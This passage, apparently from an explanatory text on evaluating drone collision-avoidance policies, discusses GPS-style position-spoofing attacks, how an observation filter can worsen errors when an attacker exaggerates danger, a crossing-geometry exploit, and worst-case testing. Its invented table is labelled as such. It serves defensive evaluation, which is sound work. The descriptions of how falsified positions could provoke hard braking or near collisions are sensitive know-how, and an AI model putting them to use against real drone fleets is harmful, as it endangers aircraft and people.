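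The operator's decision can also change q. If a fleet switches off its defence because attacks have been rare, attacking that fleet becomes more rewarding. An operator who expects deliberate attacks therefore has reason to consider the worst case too. At R = 1, the unfiltered policy has 0.67 NMACs per episode and the filtered policy has 0.08, regardless of how rare such attacks have been.

Exposure weighting still suits accidental interference, such as signal reflections or distant military jamming, because this interference doesn't change in response to the fleet's choices. For deliberate attacks, the evaluator should publish separate rates with and without an attack, along with the weighted average for several values of q.

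### Attackers who know the defence

A deliberate attacker may also adapt to the defence, and the observation filter shows how much this can matter. Suppose one drone follows another 300 m behind on an east-west route, the attacker can shift each reported position by up to 60 m, and the filter uses R_max = 0.7.

| Attack | Separation reported to an unfiltered policy | Separation after the filter |
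|---|---|---|
| None | 300 m | 216 m |
| Makes the drones look farther apart | 420 m | 336 m |
| Makes the drones look closer | 180 m | 96 m |

The filter corrects most of the error when the attacker hides danger, but it adds to the error when the attacker exaggerates danger, making a safe gap of 300 m look like an NMAC. The rear drone would probably brake hard, which could endanger a drone behind it or one on a crossing route. Zongo and Wei tested only the attacker who hides danger. They argue that this case covers milder errors, but exaggerating danger is a different kind of error rather than a milder one.

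An attacker could also exploit encounters in which the filter leaves the predicted passing distance unchanged. At a right-angled crossing with both drones flying at 20 m/s, shrinking the separation by 84 m on each axis is equivalent to moving the encounter forward by 4.2 seconds. The drones look closer, but their predicted passing distance stays the same. If the attacker shifts one drone's apparent position back along its route so that a pass at 60 m looks like a pass at 103 m, the corrected observation still shows 103 m. Only a test can show whether this misleads the policy, because that depends on how much the policy relies on distance and how much on which drone will arrive first.

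Keeping R_max secret is poor protection, since anyone who watches the drones can infer it from how early they slow down. A fair test therefore assumes that the attacker knows the defence and its settings. The evaluator fixes both, gives the attacker the same error limits as before, and searches for the false data that cause the most true NMACs with the defence running. The search should also cover the timing of the attack and any detector that triggers the defence.

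Webb and colleagues discuss such attackers but didn't simulate them. They expect their tracking method to follow a turning aircraft because it switches between a constant-velocity and a constant-acceleration model of motion. They also say that an aircraft that manoeuvres more aggressively would require new settings. A run with a turning spoofer would test both predictions.

Each version of the policy should face the attack that is worst for it. Testing both on the attack designed for the undefended policy favours the defence, as in this invented example of NMACs in 100 episodes:

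| Attack | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| Hides danger | 60 | 6 |
| Exaggerates danger | 15 | 40 |
| Worst of the two | 60 | 40 |

The defence removes 90% of the NMACs under the attack that hides danger, but a third when the attacker picks the better option each time.
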